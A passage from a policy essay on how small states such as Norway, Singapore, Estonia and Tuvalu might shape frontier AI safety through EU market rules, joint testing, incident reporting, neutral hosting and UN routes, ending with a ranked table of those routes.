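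Investment funds can be more selective. Norway's sovereign wealth fund is worth about $2 trillion and owns on average about 1.5% of the world's listed companies, including the large American technology firms. In 2025 Singapore's state investor GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority invested in Anthropic. A shareholder can ask about safety testing, vote for resolutions and sell its shares, but a 1.5% stake gives it little control over a company's decisions.

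Norway has also faced a backlash for selling shares. In August 2025 its fund dropped the American manufacturer Caterpillar over the use of the company's bulldozers in Gaza and the West Bank. The US State Department said it was "very troubled", and in November Norway's parliament suspended further ethical exclusions while the government reviewed the rules. Norway's finance minister had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in the biggest technology companies.

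In theory, Norway could help pay for a frontier model accountable to different governments. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* gives Leicht's estimate that such an allied project would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus $100 billion for every six months of delay. The $500 billion is about a quarter of Norway's fund, and the project would add another competitor to a race that many people already think is too fast.

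The United States has shown how it might respond to pressure. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Washington could also put conditions on chip licences and cloud contracts, or use security relationships to discourage countries from acting together. A year earlier, RSIS quoted an AI developer in Southeast Asia who wondered what would happen if Western powers turned off their models.

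Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment conclude in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026) that countries should find a position in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off. Brookings agrees that mutual dependence encourages restraint, but warns governments against using their supplies to apply pressure, because that would invite a confrontation. *The trouble with the middle powers project* (Straits Times, 2026) is more pessimistic, describing smaller nations as already dangerously dependent.

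The Carnegie and Brookings analyses are mainly about keeping access to AI, an aim that can conflict with making AI safer. A small state that uses its one good asset to secure access to the best models has nothing left to trade for better testing. It also can't credibly threaten to refuse an untested model if everyone knows how badly it wants access.

### Access to the European market

Small states share their strongest economic tool with larger ones. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a powerful general-purpose model for evaluation, restrict the model or order it off the market, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Brookings notes that access to the European market has changed the behaviour of large American technology companies before.

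The EU's 17 small members have real influence over these rules. Most EU laws need the support of 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65% of the population. The small members meet the first condition by themselves, and any 13 governments can block a law. But the 17 have only about 19% of the EU's people, so they can't pass a law without several of the large countries. Estonia or Ireland could therefore call for compulsory outside testing of frontier models, but would also have to win over France or Germany.

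Companies can respond to strict rules by releasing products late in Europe, as Apple and Meta have done with AI features. President Trump has threatened tariffs on countries that regulate American technology firms. The AI Act also mainly covers models that developers put on the European market, so a dangerous model that a company used only inside its American offices might not be covered.

Small states outside the EU can use trade agreements as a weaker version of the same tool. Huxiu's *国际AI治理，区域国家集团在中美狭缝之间先达成了共识* (2026), a Chinese digest of an article from Australia's Lowy Institute, cites the binding rules on data in Singapore's digital trade agreement with Australia. A country that breaks such rules can lose trade benefits, so it has more reason to comply than it would with a voluntary guideline. But the agreements bind only their members, and the United States and China are unlikely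 to accept AI testing requirements in return for easier trade with Singapore.

### Testing, reporting and hosting

Some small states can offer larger ones help instead of threatening them. At a Singapore–China business forum in September 2026, Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, suggested that rivals with different laws might still agree on credible evaluations, extra safeguards when a model crosses a capability threshold, and incident reports. He also wanted communication channels that stay open "even when competition is intense", Lee reports.

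Joint tests can establish what a model does before governments debate how to respond to it. Singapore has run such tests, and larger countries might accept the results more readily from a partner with no frontier developer of its own. The limit is access, since a small state's institute can download an open model but needs the developer's permission to examine a closed one before release.

Incident reporting requires less cooperation. A government can use its own contracts to require suppliers to report serious failures, and several governments can share the reports. One small customer would have little bargaining power, but companies would find it harder to refuse a standard clause used by 30 governments. The reports would mostly cover products in use and would miss accidents inside a laboratory unless the laboratory's staff or home government disclosed them.

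Norway has useful experience with inspections that must protect secrets. From 2007, Norwegian and British experts studied how inspectors could verify that a country was dismantling a nuclear warhead. They built a device that could confirm the presence of weapons-grade plutonium without revealing how the warhead worked. An AI agreement would need something similar, because neither American nor Chinese developers will let a rival's inspectors copy their models. Norway and Britain's new partnership on AI testing would be a natural place to work on this, although nobody yet knows whether an equivalent of the plutonium detector is possible for AI.

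Neutral hosting is the oldest of these services. A host can make a meeting possible and sometimes suggest an agenda, but the outcome depends on what the visiting governments want. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Iceland in 1986 and agreed the following year to eliminate a class of nuclear missiles, while North Korea kept its nuclear weapons after Kim Jong Un met Donald Trump in Singapore in 2018. If Washington and Beijing wanted technical talks about AI accidents, Singapore or Switzerland could provide a venue, experts trusted by both sides, and a draft text.

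Hosts can also invite companies. As cooperation between governments weakens, Teo Chee Hean, chairman of the Singaporean state investor Temasek, has argued for "polylateral" arrangements on AI guardrails that include businesses and charities (CNA, *Small countries need more cooperation with companies, NGOs in fractured world*, 2026). A similar mix of participants produced the Singapore Consensus, but that was a research agenda, and persuading the same people to accept obligations would be much harder.

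### Which routes could change conduct

The ranking below depends mostly on whether a route could change what a frontier developer or its home government does, and then on how soon it could do so.

| Rank | Route | What it could plausibly change | Likely time | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EU market rules | Testing and documentation of models sold in Europe | Months under existing law, years for new law | Small members need large ones; the US may retaliate |
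| 2 | Testing, reporting and hosting | What governments know about models, and whether rivals talk | Months | Developers and superpowers can decline |
| 3 | General Assembly votes | UN investigations, reports and institutions | About a year | No power over companies |
| 4 | Advisory opinion | Regulation and court rulings in willing countries | One to three years | Major powers can ignore it |
| 5 | Treaty without the leading powers | Members' own purchases and hosting, perhaps a wider norm | Several years | No frontier developer is bound |
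| 6 | Withholding assets | Briefly, a company's costs or plans | Immediate | Few assets are irreplaceable, and retaliation is easy |

The second and third places in the table are close. Hosting a successful negotiation between the United States and China would matter more than anything else listed, but a small state can't make that happen, while it can nearly always help win a vote.

The order also depends on the country. Estonia can use the first route and most of the others. Tuvalu has no seat in the EU, no testing institute and no significant data centres, so its best options are the General Assembly, where it has the same vote as the United States, and the court. It already knows the procedure for using both.
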